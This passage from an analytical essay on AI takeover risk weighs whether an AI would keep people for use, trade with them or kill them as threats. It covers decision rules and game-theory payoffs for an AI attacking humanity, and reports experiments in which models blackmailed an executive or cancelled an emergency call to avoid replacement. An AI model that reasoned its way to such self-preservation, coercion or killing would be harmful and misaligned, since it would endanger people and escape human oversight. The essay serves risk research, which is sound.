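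People are also a source of information. Turchin points out that everyone carries knowledge and memories that an AI could easily record now but might never be able to reconstruct after their death. He also thinks an AI would want to simulate human history, because knowing how often a species like ours produces an AI would help it predict what kinds of alien AI it might meet. The simulation would be easier with living people to study. The AI might also keep some people to trade with those aliens.

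People might also prove useful in ways that nobody has thought of yet. An AI that spares them can still kill them later, but may find it very hard to bring them back once they are dead. Turchin therefore advises a young AI to avoid irreversible steps while it is still learning. Similar appeals include the arguments that people would happily go on producing training data and that an AI that respected human property would look more trustworthy to other AIs. Even if people turned out to have nothing to offer, the AI could give them a few centuries to develop something useful.

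Turchin considers it safe to say that people are worth at least 1 per cent of all the resources an AI could have, but he doesn't calculate this figure, and nothing on his list comes close to justifying it. He puts the chance that his message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 per cent. When he posted a summary of an earlier version online, a reader objected that arguments against exterminating humanity are weak evidence when they come from somebody who badly wants to survive. Turchin replied that an AI should still analyse them. That is fair, since a person's motive for making an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound, but most of his arguments give an AI reason to keep only a few people.

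The clearest example is the argument from unknown uses, which holds that an AI might keep people because they could turn out to be valuable. Keeping five thousand people would preserve nearly all of that chance, while keeping eight billion would take 1.6 million times as many places to live. By Turchin's own estimates, a space habitat for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tonnes, at ten tonnes per person, while a base for a small group would weigh a few thousand tonnes at most. Storing information about people would take only a few milligrams of advanced computing material. If the AI could later recreate people from that information, it could preserve their possible value without keeping anyone alive.

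### Would an AI trade with people?

An AI might also pay people for what they can do. Sceptics often answer that we don't trade with ants. In *We don’t trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that this is because nobody can explain a bargain to ants, and an ant might not remember its side of the agreement five minutes later. She thinks ants could otherwise do plenty that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. She guesses that the colony might work for $5, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which she thinks is more than a small cafeteria drops in crumbs.

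The comparison with ants is misleading in this respect, because an AI could explain its offers to people. Communication can make trade possible between species. For example, macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them for food. Grace adds that it can be worth trading with a creature that has no skills at all to get it out of the way. If ants understood the offer, people could get them to leave the house in exchange for only a plate of honey in the garden.

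Getting out of an AI's way is a poor basis for survival, however, because killing people would also clear the way. The AI would have a reason to evict them instead if that were easier. Grace argues more convincingly that an AI might become very powerful before it could do everything that people do, which would leave them some niche work for a while. She accepts that this would probably end. Ants can still do many things that people can't, but people may eventually have no such advantage over AI.

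Soares, partly responding to Grace, expects a capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't need to be paid. He thinks cows have survived partly because nobody can yet turn their parts into something more useful than a cow. The number of cows could also collapse if laboratories learn to grow good meat.

His reply is more convincing if it also covers the land, food and energy each person uses, because these are worth far more than the atoms in a human body.

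### When trade pays too little to live on

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. Two countries can both gain if each specialises in the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods, even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade reduces the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45.

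The same reasoning applies to an AI and a person. Suppose in a day an AI using 24 kilowatt-hours of electricity can either design 400 parts or inspect 40 pumps, while a person can either design one part or inspect ten pumps. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten designs for every pump it inspects. The person gives up only a tenth of a design, so it makes sense for the person to inspect the pumps.

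If the AI gives the person five designs for each pump inspected, the person ends the day with 50 designs instead of one. Producing them takes the AI an eighth of a machine-day, or 3 kilowatt-hours. The AI would have needed a quarter of a machine-day, or 6 kilowatt-hours, to inspect the ten pumps itself, so it also gains from the trade.

The person still has to eat, and a human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. If farmland turns 1 per cent of the sunlight it receives into food, which is generous, feeding one person takes 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day. Solar panels that are 20 per cent efficient could turn the same sunlight into 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The AI could do the inspections itself for 6 kilowatt-hours, so a full day's work is worth at most an eighth of what the AI could get from the land that feeds the worker, before counting housing, heating or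 clean water.

The figures for the two jobs are invented, and the sums leave out the cost of building machines and panels. The example still shows that both sides can gain from a trade that leaves one of them starving. Ricardo's law identifies who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone. *On comparative advantage and AGI* raises the question of how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Having some task left to do doesn't ensure that they would.

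A person who owns the farmland can live off it and inspect pumps for extra income, but someone who has to rent it would be outbid by an AI that could get 48 kilowatt-hours a day from the land.

Optimists expect wages to stay higher because machines will be scarce. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that limited computing power forces machines to specialise, leaving people the work that depends on judgement, physical presence and improvisation. The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar argument about limits such as the supply of chips. In the example, suppose that the AI can't get any more machines, and that a machine-day on its most valuable work is worth 2,400 kilowatt-hours to it. The quarter of a machine-day needed for the pumps is then worth 600 kilowatt-hours, so the AI could pay the person up to twelve times what they need for food.

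So people's wage depends on whether the AI is short of machines or of land and energy. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* accepts Smith's account of ordinary labour markets, where people keep jobs that others could do better, but doubts that it holds when AIs are better than people at everything. Smith's argument looks weakest after a loss of control, because an AI in the middle of an industrial expansion could keep building chip factories but couldn't create more land on Earth. Plentiful energy from space would ease the competition for land, but it would also make the machines that compete with people for work cheaper to run.

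### Taking people's resources instead of trading

In the pump example, the AI saves 3 kilowatt-hours a day by trading, but it would gain 48 if it could easily seize the worker's land. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a more extreme case, in which an AI can make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. A person who makes a hundred videos a day uses enough energy for the AI to make 50,000. Even if the world were to end in a day, the AI would try to take that energy with just a one in fifty thousand chance of success. If it had a longer future to gain, it would accept even worse odds, unless it could lose a great deal by failing. Comparative advantage therefore helps people who already have some protection against theft, but it doesn't provide that protection.

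Ricardo's model assumes that each side can refuse to trade and live on its own. In his example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each country trades only if that leaves it better off than making both for itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines that a dictator of England conquers Portugal instead. He would still want the Portuguese to do the work they do best, but he would decide whether they benefited. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading with being left alone, and does not rule out that one side could do better by killing the other and taking its belongings.

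European colonists in North America bought furs from the people already living there and also took their land. The trade didn't prevent this, because the colonists could do both at once and the land eventually became worth more to them than the trade. An AI could likewise pay people for their work while gradually acquiring everything they needed to live independently.

A better reason to expect an AI to respect human property is that it might need rules against theft in its dealings with other AIs, and might worry that breaking them with people would weaken them for everyone. Legal rights for AIs could strengthen this incentive by giving them property to lose. But rules that protect AIs from each other need not protect people. Slaveholders had elaborate property laws that counted slaves as property. Similarly, AIs that could distinguish people from AIs might respect one another's factories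 and still divide people's farmland among themselves.

### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers made redundant by machines. The economist Wassily Leontief used them in 1966 as a warning about human jobs. Farming, transport and war still depended on horses in 1910, after decades of rapid industrial progress. By 1960 horses were obsolete in all three, and their number in the United States had fallen by 85 per cent, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, who doesn't cite a source, gives a peak of about 20 million in 1912 and a low of 4.5 million in 1959, a fall of 78 per cent. The same reader puts the population today at about 6.65 million.

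Horses must have kept a comparative advantage in something, but they were expensive to keep. Early in the twentieth century, roughly a quarter of America's harvested cropland was used to feed horses and mules, and tractors freed that land for other crops. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but its work was rarely worth the cost of feeding it.

The decline in horses didn't require mass slaughter. A fall of 85 per cent over fifty years averages a little under 4 per cent a year, and owners could achieve much of that by breeding fewer foals. A human population could also shrink to extinction without any killing if an AI controlled fertility, or if people could no longer afford to raise children.

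The analogy fails because people, unlike horses, can own property, refuse work and bargain over its terms. Horses also had no economy of their own, so when their owners stopped needing them, they had nobody else to work for. People can grow food and trade with one another even if no AI will pay them, as long as they keep enough land, water and energy, so losing their farms would be much more dangerous for them than losing their jobs.

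In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) replies to critics who used the horse analogy against him. He had argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise and become more productive by working with them. He also argued that people own the AIs and would spend some of the proceeds on goods and services from other people. He grants that higher wages aren't guaranteed. The long rise in American unemployment ended in 1982, when the rate passed 10 per cent and Leontief's warning about workers looked accurate.

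These are good reasons to doubt that, in an ordinary economy, people will share the fate of horses, but they are much less reassuring after a loss of control. Shares in an AI company are worth something because courts and police will enforce the owners' rights, and a superhuman AI that people can't restrain would not need to pay dividends. People would then be closer to the position of horses than Tabarrok's argument assumes, though they could still understand what was happening and try to resist.

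### How many people would an AI need?

An AI that found people useful might not want to keep all of them. How many it needed would depend on what it used them for. The entries below are rough judgements, since nobody has modelled these numbers.

| What the AI wants from people | How many it might need | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and maintenance | Perhaps hundreds of millions at first, including those who feed and house the workers | Robots and automated factories |
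| Political cover | A few active helpers, in a society that still looks normal | Enough power to rule openly |
| Knowledge | Anyone who knows something that isn't written down | Recordings or brain scans |
| Scientific study | A few thousand | Simulations, or living tissue |
| Uses not yet known | A small breeding population, or nobody | Frozen embryos, DNA or stored data |

An AI that needed human labour would keep more people alive than one that needed them for anything else, but labour is also the use it would have the strongest reason to automate. Human workers need sleep, go on strike, take two decades to grow up and could turn off the power. An AI might have reason to keep people for scientific study, or for uses it had not yet discovered, for much longer, but it would need very few of them. If five thousand people survived, they would be one in 1.6 million of today's population. A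 forecast that an AI will keep people because they are useful could therefore be correct even if more than 99.9999 per cent of them died.

The AI would have no use for everyone else, but it might not kill them. Turchin suggests that people who had outlived their usefulness might survive as a kind of rubbish, because clearing them away would take more effort than their atoms were worth. That might be true of an AI that had moved most of its industry into space. But an AI that wanted people's land, or expected trouble from them, would still have a reason to get rid of them.

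The AI might keep the few people it spared in a rotating space habitat, which would take far less material than a planet and would be easier to control. It could limit births, and it could cut off the air or release a sedative if the residents rebelled. They would be safe from extinction for as long as the AI wanted to keep them, but they would have no say in that decision.

### Farming and forced labour

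Even if people stayed useful, they wouldn't necessarily be treated well. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Being useful protects the species but not the individual animal. Chickens bred for meat usually die at about six weeks old, though chickens can live for several years. Hatcheries that supply egg farms kill most male chicks within a day or so, because they won't lay eggs and don't put on enough meat to be worth feeding. An AI that needed human workers might likewise decide that children, the old and the sick weren't worth keeping, unless the workers would only cooperate if it looked after their families.

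The AI could also force people to work. Employers pay wages because workers can leave, but after a takeover workers might have nowhere to go. The AI would have to watch people who wanted to escape, though a very capable one could probably do this with little effort. Frightened workers are also often bad at jobs that call for initiative. The AI might find it easier to get people's cooperation by giving them medicine, entertainment and a comfortable life, which would take few of its resources.

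The pump example suggests a limit on exploitation. The worker there produces 6 kilowatt-hours of value a day and takes up land worth 48, so the AI would lose by enslaving them, even if it never paid a wage. Long-term forced labour makes sense only if people produce more than their upkeep. Their work would keep them alive only under the same condition, so if people survived because of their labour, the AI would also gain by exploiting them.

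An AI might then try to raise people's output or reduce their upkeep. Breeders have made chickens that grow to about four times the weight of a 1950s bird at the same age, and many have leg and heart problems as a result. A human generation takes about 25 years, so selective breeding would need centuries to achieve what genetic engineering, drugs or brain implants might do far sooner. An AI whose industry doubled every few months would have little reason to wait for any of these, because improving its robots would almost certainly be quicker.

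Turchin quotes a Reddit user who considers the farming of human brain tissue the worst case that seems realistic. The user expects that breeding whole people for the tissue would soon become unnecessary, and thinks human livestock would more probably produce some kind of information. People might also be kept like guide dogs, for something they do better than their owners, or like pets, mainly for entertainment. People would survive as captives in all these cases, but we can't tell from their usefulness alone whether they would live more like a pet spaniel or a battery hen.

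### Why some of these outcomes could be worse than extinction

People who study s-risks worry about arguments that would persuade an AI to keep people without giving it any reason to treat them well. Almost everything on Turchin's list has this problem. An AI that wants information, labour or a stock of human DNA can get it even from people who would rather be dead.

The argument that such a future would be worse than extinction is simple arithmetic, if one accepts its assumptions. Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all the good lives that might have followed, but nobody suffers afterwards. If an AI keeps *N* people for *T* years in conditions so bad that each year of life is worse than not existing, by an amount *s*, the total harm is *N* × *T* × *s*. With enough people or enough time, that total can exceed any fixed loss from extinction.

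People who value human survival for its own sake may reject the comparison, as may those who think captives always have some chance of being freed. It also requires judging when a life is worse than nothing, and people disagree about that even in ordinary medical cases. It doesn't apply to all captivity, since captives could live long and pleasant lives.

The total amount of suffering would also depend on how many people the AI kept. Five thousand people kept in misery for a century would suffer for a combined 500,000 years. That would be an atrocity, but a small one compared with the eight billion years of life that today's population collectively experiences each year. Suffering on an enormous scale would require the AI to have a use for enormous numbers of people, and biological people are slow to produce and take a lot of resources to keep alive.

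An AI might keep digital people in large numbers. Turchin suggests that it might use uploaded human minds as components of its own mind or to control robots, and it could copy a useful upload as easily as any other software. His proposal to simulate human history could involve still larger numbers. Well over 100 billion people have been born so far, so a thousand full simulations of the past would contain more than 100 trillion lives, along with all the wars, plagues and famines. If simulated people can suffer, this would be one of the worst outcomes in the debate, and it could happen after the last biological human had died.

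Nobody knows whether simulated people would feel anital anything, and an AI might not need to simulate them in that much detail if a cruder model worked just as well. The biggest reason to doubt that people kept for their usefulness would suffer is that suffering is seldom useful in itself. Farmers don't want their hens to be miserable, but they accept it because better conditions cost money. A superhuman AI might be able to keep its captives healthy and content with very little effort, or redesign them so that they didn't mind. But if it valued them only for their usefulness, it would have a reason to do so only if their misery interfered with their work.

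## Would an AI kill people because they are a threat?

The workers an early AI depended on would be among those best placed to stop it, since people who can repair a power station can also switch it off. The AI might therefore decide that it was safer without them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that major harm may follow if people compete with a powerful AI for resources or become an obstacle to its goals. Whether the AI would kill them depends on how much damage they could do and what other ways it had to stop them.

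### What people could still do to an AI

While people are still in control, they can switch an AI off, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, so it might attack them to escape that control. It could remain vulnerable for some time after it escapes, because people who can't shut it down may still be able to cut its power lines, bomb its data centres or help another AI against it.

People can obstruct an AI without meaning to. In Bengio's example, an AI asked to fix climate change kills much of humanity because human activity is the main obstacle. Nobody in the example is resisting the AI, but people still count as a threat because the AI expects their behaviour to defeat its goal. Supplying everyone with clean electricity would also remove much of the obstacle, so the threat alone doesn't explain why the AI would choose to kill.

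Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people could threaten a superhuman AI even if no army could hurt it, because a civilisation that has just built one such AI could build another that might be a match for the first. The first AI could try to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people built next, or watch people closely enough to catch every attempt to build a rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier, because clever opponents would keep trying to evade the surveillance.

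His argument leaves out an easier option, which is to control the hardware people would need to build another superhuman AI. With anything like today's methods, that takes advanced chips, large data centres and a great deal of electricity. An AI could seize or destroy these without killing most people. It would then have to watch for hidden stocks of chips and attempts to rebuild chip factories, which is much easier than watching everything that eight billion people do. This approach would work less well if someone found a way to build a superhuman AI on ordinary computers.

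The danger from a rival also depends heavily on timing. If the first AI's industry doubled every month, it would be about 17 million times its original size after two years, and a new AI built with the resources available to humans would start too far behind to catch up. But in the first few weeks, another laboratory might be close to finishing an equally capable system. The AI would then have a strong reason to stop that laboratory, but hardly any reason to kill a farmer on another continent.

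### Why a weaker AI may have more reason to kill

Over much of the range of AI power, a more powerful AI may be less likely to kill people to protect itself. Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or it might find no other way to be sure that people were harmless. He considers this motive negligible in a very powerful AI, because he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion.

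Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger fraction of people, because it would find it harder to make a takeover nearly certain without doing so. If the takeover left it short of total dominance, it might kill most of the survivors to keep the power it had gained. Failed takeover attempts could be deadly too, and having many rogue AIs at large makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. But he notes that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies during a transitional period.

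A simple decision rule can make the comparison clearer. The rule is only an illustration devised here, and the numbers for the weak AI are invented. The AI spares people if

**(chance they do harm × the loss) + cost of guarding them < cost and risk of killing them.**

Suppose a weak AI would probably win a war against people, and everything it hopes to achieve is worth 100 points. If it spares people, they have a 20 per cent chance of destroying it, an expected loss of 20 points, and guarding them uses up another 5. If it tries to kill them, it has a 10 per cent chance of failing and being destroyed, an expected loss of 10 points, and it loses another 5 in wrecked power stations and dead workers. The AI therefore chooses to kill people, because its expected loss is 15 points rather than 25.

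If an even weaker AI had an 80 per cent chance of failing in an attack, its expected loss from attacking would be at least 80 points, and it would do better to cooperate or wait. By this rule, the most dangerous AI is one that expects to win but would still be in danger from people if it didn't attack.

Great power would remove most of an AI's reason to fear people, but it would also make killing them easier. Christiano's figures can serve as rough inputs for a very strong AI. Sparing people would carry a one in a billion chance of losing everything, and guarding them would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, so its total expected loss would be just over a billionth. If killing people would lose it one part in a hundred million, perhaps in information it could have got from them, it spares them. If killing them would lose it only one part in ten billion, it kills them. These amounts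 are so small that almost any other reason to keep people or get rid of them would decide what the AI does.

In a reply to Soares, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that even several superintelligent "AI police" per human would need little energy compared with what people's bodies use, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's total resources. The guards would be copies of systems the AI society already used everywhere else, and they could also run the human habitat.

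The share of an AI's resources needed to guard people depends on when it has to do it. Suppose each person had two guards and each guard drew a kilowatt, roughly what one advanced AI chip uses today. Guarding eight billion people would take 16 trillion watts, about four fifths of the energy humanity now uses. A young AI could not spare that much, but an AI that had captured the Sun's whole output would need only about one part in 24 trillion of it. Shulman's reply therefore works well against the claim that a mature superhuman AI would have to kill people to be safe, but it is much less reassuring about the first months. The AI might get through those months by guarding only the places where people could do serious damage.

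The rule also treats killing everyone and sparing everyone as the only choices. An AI could instead disarm people, hold hostages, or kill a few hundred officials and engineers. It would have a reason to kill everyone only if each of these options left more danger than it would accept.

### Why each side might strike first

People would be making similar calculations about the AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein model the conflict with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. They focus mainly on "moderate-power" AIs, which people can't reliably control but which would run real risks in a war. They expect this range of power to be wide and to include some AIs much more capable than people.

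The model assumes current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its developer's by 40 per cent. The developer would gain by replacing it with an AI whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the law would support that decision. If the first AI resisted to protect its goals, the police and perhaps the army would side with the developer, which gives the AI a reason to treat all of them as opponents. Everyone would bear the risk of retaliation, although the developer would get most of the benefit of shutting the AI down.

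A limited attack would be unwise for either side. An AI that killed only the executive who was trying to shut it down would face reprisals from many more people, while an AI that people had disabled for a week might return better prepared. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat an attack as an attempt to destroy the other side or disempower it permanently. They give these illustrative payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
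|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; people 1,000 | AIs 5,000; people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0; people 5,000 | AIs 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

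The danger is greater if people think that AIs will soon be stronger than they are, because people then have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Threatening an AI with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

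The model's result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. The model assumes that attacking is better than having to defend, and that the winner gains more from conquest than from peace. If war would be worse for each side than surrender, attacking would no longer be the best reply to an attack, and a side that was sure the other would fight might back down. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model also treats humanity as one player, although a government might well refuse to risk a war just to protect a company's investment.

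### Could enforceable rights keep the peace?

One remedy is to promise AIs that people won't shut them down or change their goals. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this can work if people still get most of the benefit of the AIs' labour. The AIs receive 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war, and people receive 3,500, more than they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if people later stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs would do better to attack.

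The arrangement is also fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so together they need more than 4,000. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide, and no version of the promise would work. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking it.

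Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, much as corporations can. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Property rights would let it keep the computing power, and the right to sue would stop people from extracting better terms by threatening to damage the AI.

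Each bargain in the model is worth 3 points to each side, and an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack. If both sides expect to keep trading, peace becomes the better choice.

This result depends on how much the two sides value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains, but that is true only up to a point. If future gains lose a fraction *d* of their value with each bargain, endless trade is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one bargain a day, that allows a yearly discount of up to about 20 per cent, so ordinary impatience would not end the peace. But a risk of attack has much the same effect as discounting. If the AI thought there was about a one in five chance each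 year that people would attack it, striking first would be about as good for it as continuing to trade.

Trust would matter even if trade were worth more than war. Salib and Goldstein note that their improved game has two equilibria, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. With their payoffs, if a future of trade were worth 6,000 to each side, each would need to believe that the other was more likely than not to keep the peace. If it were worth 10,000, a one in six chance of the other side keeping the peace would be enough. They hope that granting AIs legal rights would signal people's peaceful intentions, and that a long record of honoured contracts would add to that trust.

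They also cite evidence from human conflicts that commerce can discourage violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies needed broadly similar things and could not replace one another, so the findings are weak evidence about trade with a superhuman AI.

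A more basic problem is that in the model, the winner of a war gets a fixed prize, while the value of trade keeps growing. But a victorious AI would keep its factories and could build more, so its gains from winning would grow too. For peace to be the better option, trade with people would have to be worth more to the AI than everything it could do with their land and energy after killing them. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer. They think trade could remain worthwhile well after AIs had surpassed people at every task, as long as the AIs weren't short of something people need to live, such as energy.

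War also destroys things that both sides want, which leaves room for a deal. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, so each expects to end up with 40 per cent. Any peaceful division that gives both more than that is better for both than fighting. But if the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from a war, and people only 4 per cent. A deal would still be possible, but people would have to accept less than 24 per cent. If the AI were sure to win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave them a share.

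Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights would make no difference to such a "high-power" AI, and that "We are dead either way." That doesn't follow from its power alone, because an AI that can kill people at no risk still needs a reason to do it. In their model, the reason is that it wants the resources people use. By then people would belong in the irrelevant class, and their survival would depend on whether the AI was willing to give up even a tiny amount of those resources for them.

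Rights could also help a moderate-power AI become a high-power one. It could earn money, buy computing power and political influence, and attack once it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the war. This reply relies on their model, in which war without rights is practically certain. If the AI would have stayed peaceful without rights, or if people could have stopped it early, giving it rights would have made things worse.

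To reduce this danger, they suggest attaching duties to the rights. AIs might have to log how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. But somebody would have to enforce these duties, so the proposal is a way to avoid a war while people still have control. Companies might also resist it, because an AI that keeps its earnings is worth less to its owner. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *44* (2025), Salib discussed whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights.

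People could also try to deter an AI from attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an imperfect off switch could make war damaging for an AI. They also suggest a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs badly but people only modestly. By the decision rule above, the second idea seems safer. People could use an off switch at any time, so it makes both sparing them and attacking them more dangerous for the AI. A system that went off only after an attack would make killing people more dangerous for the AI without giving it another reason to do so. But the system would fail if the AI disabled it first, and a false alarm could start the war it was meant to prevent.

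### Have AI systems harmed people to avoid replacement?

Game theory shows what an AI with certain goals would have reason to do, but training might produce AIs that behave quite differently. The most relevant experiments are in "Agentic Misalignment", published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers ordinary office jobs at fictional companies, with access to email. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them, some that its plans conflicted with their assigned goal, and some learned both.

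In the best-known test, the model also discovered that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the automatic emergency call. Most models cancelled it at least some of the time. Telling models not to endanger people made harmful behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

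This is close to what the threatening class predicts. These models harmed the person who was about to stop them, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 harmed an outsider that happened to have something they wanted. But the models acted against one fictional man and showed no interest in harming people in general.

The scenarios were contrived, as Anthropic acknowledged. Its researchers had put the threat, the compromising secret and the means of using it in front of the model and closed off most of the harmless alternatives. A model might have treated this as a story with an expected ending. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that it was not only acting out a story, though what a model writes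 about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes and too little on proper controls.

Anthropic has since reported that its newer models hardly ever resort to blackmail in these scenarios. This may be because training has improved, or because the models suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion. The original results show that, under artificial conditions, some models would harm a person to avoid being replaced. They don't show how often a superhuman AI would do so, and the later results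 are too ambiguous to show that developers have solved the problem.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

An AI with a reason to kill everyone might still be unable to do it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines whether AI could cause human extinction and leaves the AI's motives aside. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this.

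The researchers considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but people are so numerous and widely spread that some would probably survive. The researchers judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary global warming would also leave some places habitable, but they concluded that a deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet could make all of it uninhabitable.

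According to Scientific American, an AI would have to do four things to succeed by any of these routes: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. The researchers thought extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident in any of their scenarios. But they considered it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) sums up the research as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could still cause considerable devastation.

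The fourth requirement rules out extinction for as long as the AI needs human workers, however dangerous they are to it, but the AI could still kill a great many people. The study covers only the death of every human being, so its reassuring findings don't apply to disasters that leave survivors.

The study is also a poor guide to what a superhuman AI could do with technology that people haven't invented. It covers each of the three means separately, though The Sociable reports its caveat that a real adversary might combine them. The conclusion that extinction requires intent applies to the study's scenarios, but industrial expansion could kill people without that intent.

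The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the RAND study underestimates what an AI could do after people had lost control, when it would no longer have to hide or act quickly and might have billions of years to kill everyone. The group points out that past genocides needed only simple technology once the killers were in charge. This is a strong objection to the idea that people would remain safe because a sudden attack is difficult.

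Self-protection is a less convincing reason to expect an AI to kill everyone. Scattered survivors without electricity could not build a rival AI, and tracking down the last of them would be the hardest part of the killing. An AI that attacked people only because they were dangerous would have little reason to continue once they weren't. It might worry that their descendants would rebuild in a few centuries, but by then it would probably be so much stronger that watching them would take almost none of its resources.

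## When the AI cares about people or is hostile to them

An AI that wanted people dead as an end in itself would keep looking for survivors even after they were harmless, and even if the search took more resources than they could ever threaten. An AI with the opposite motive would look after people and expect nothing in return. Classifying people as irrelevant, useful or threatening to the AI doesn't account for either case.

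### Preferences the three classes leave out

Each class describes what people are worth to an AI pursuing other goals. But an AI might also have goals about people, such as wanting them to live, be happy, obey, suffer or disappear.

The share *w* is the most that an AI would give up to keep people alive. It is positive if the AI cares about people and negative if the AI would give up resources to be rid of them. Suppose that people's knowledge is worth a billionth of an AI's resources, after subtracting their upkeep. An AI with no feelings about people would keep them, but one willing to give up a millionth of its resources to be rid of them would kill them even though they were useful.

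In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said the real crux is whether the AI cares about people or is hostile to them. He argued that it would lose so little by sparing people that even a tiny preference for or against them would outweigh anything it gained by taking their resources.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

Slight care is a preference for human survival so weak that the AI would devote only a tiny share of its resources to it. Christiano thinks that an AI could easily have such a preference, because preferences form in messy ways. People have many odd concerns on which they would happily spend a trillionth of their income. Training could leave an AI with just as many, and one of them might be concern for the civilisation that built it.

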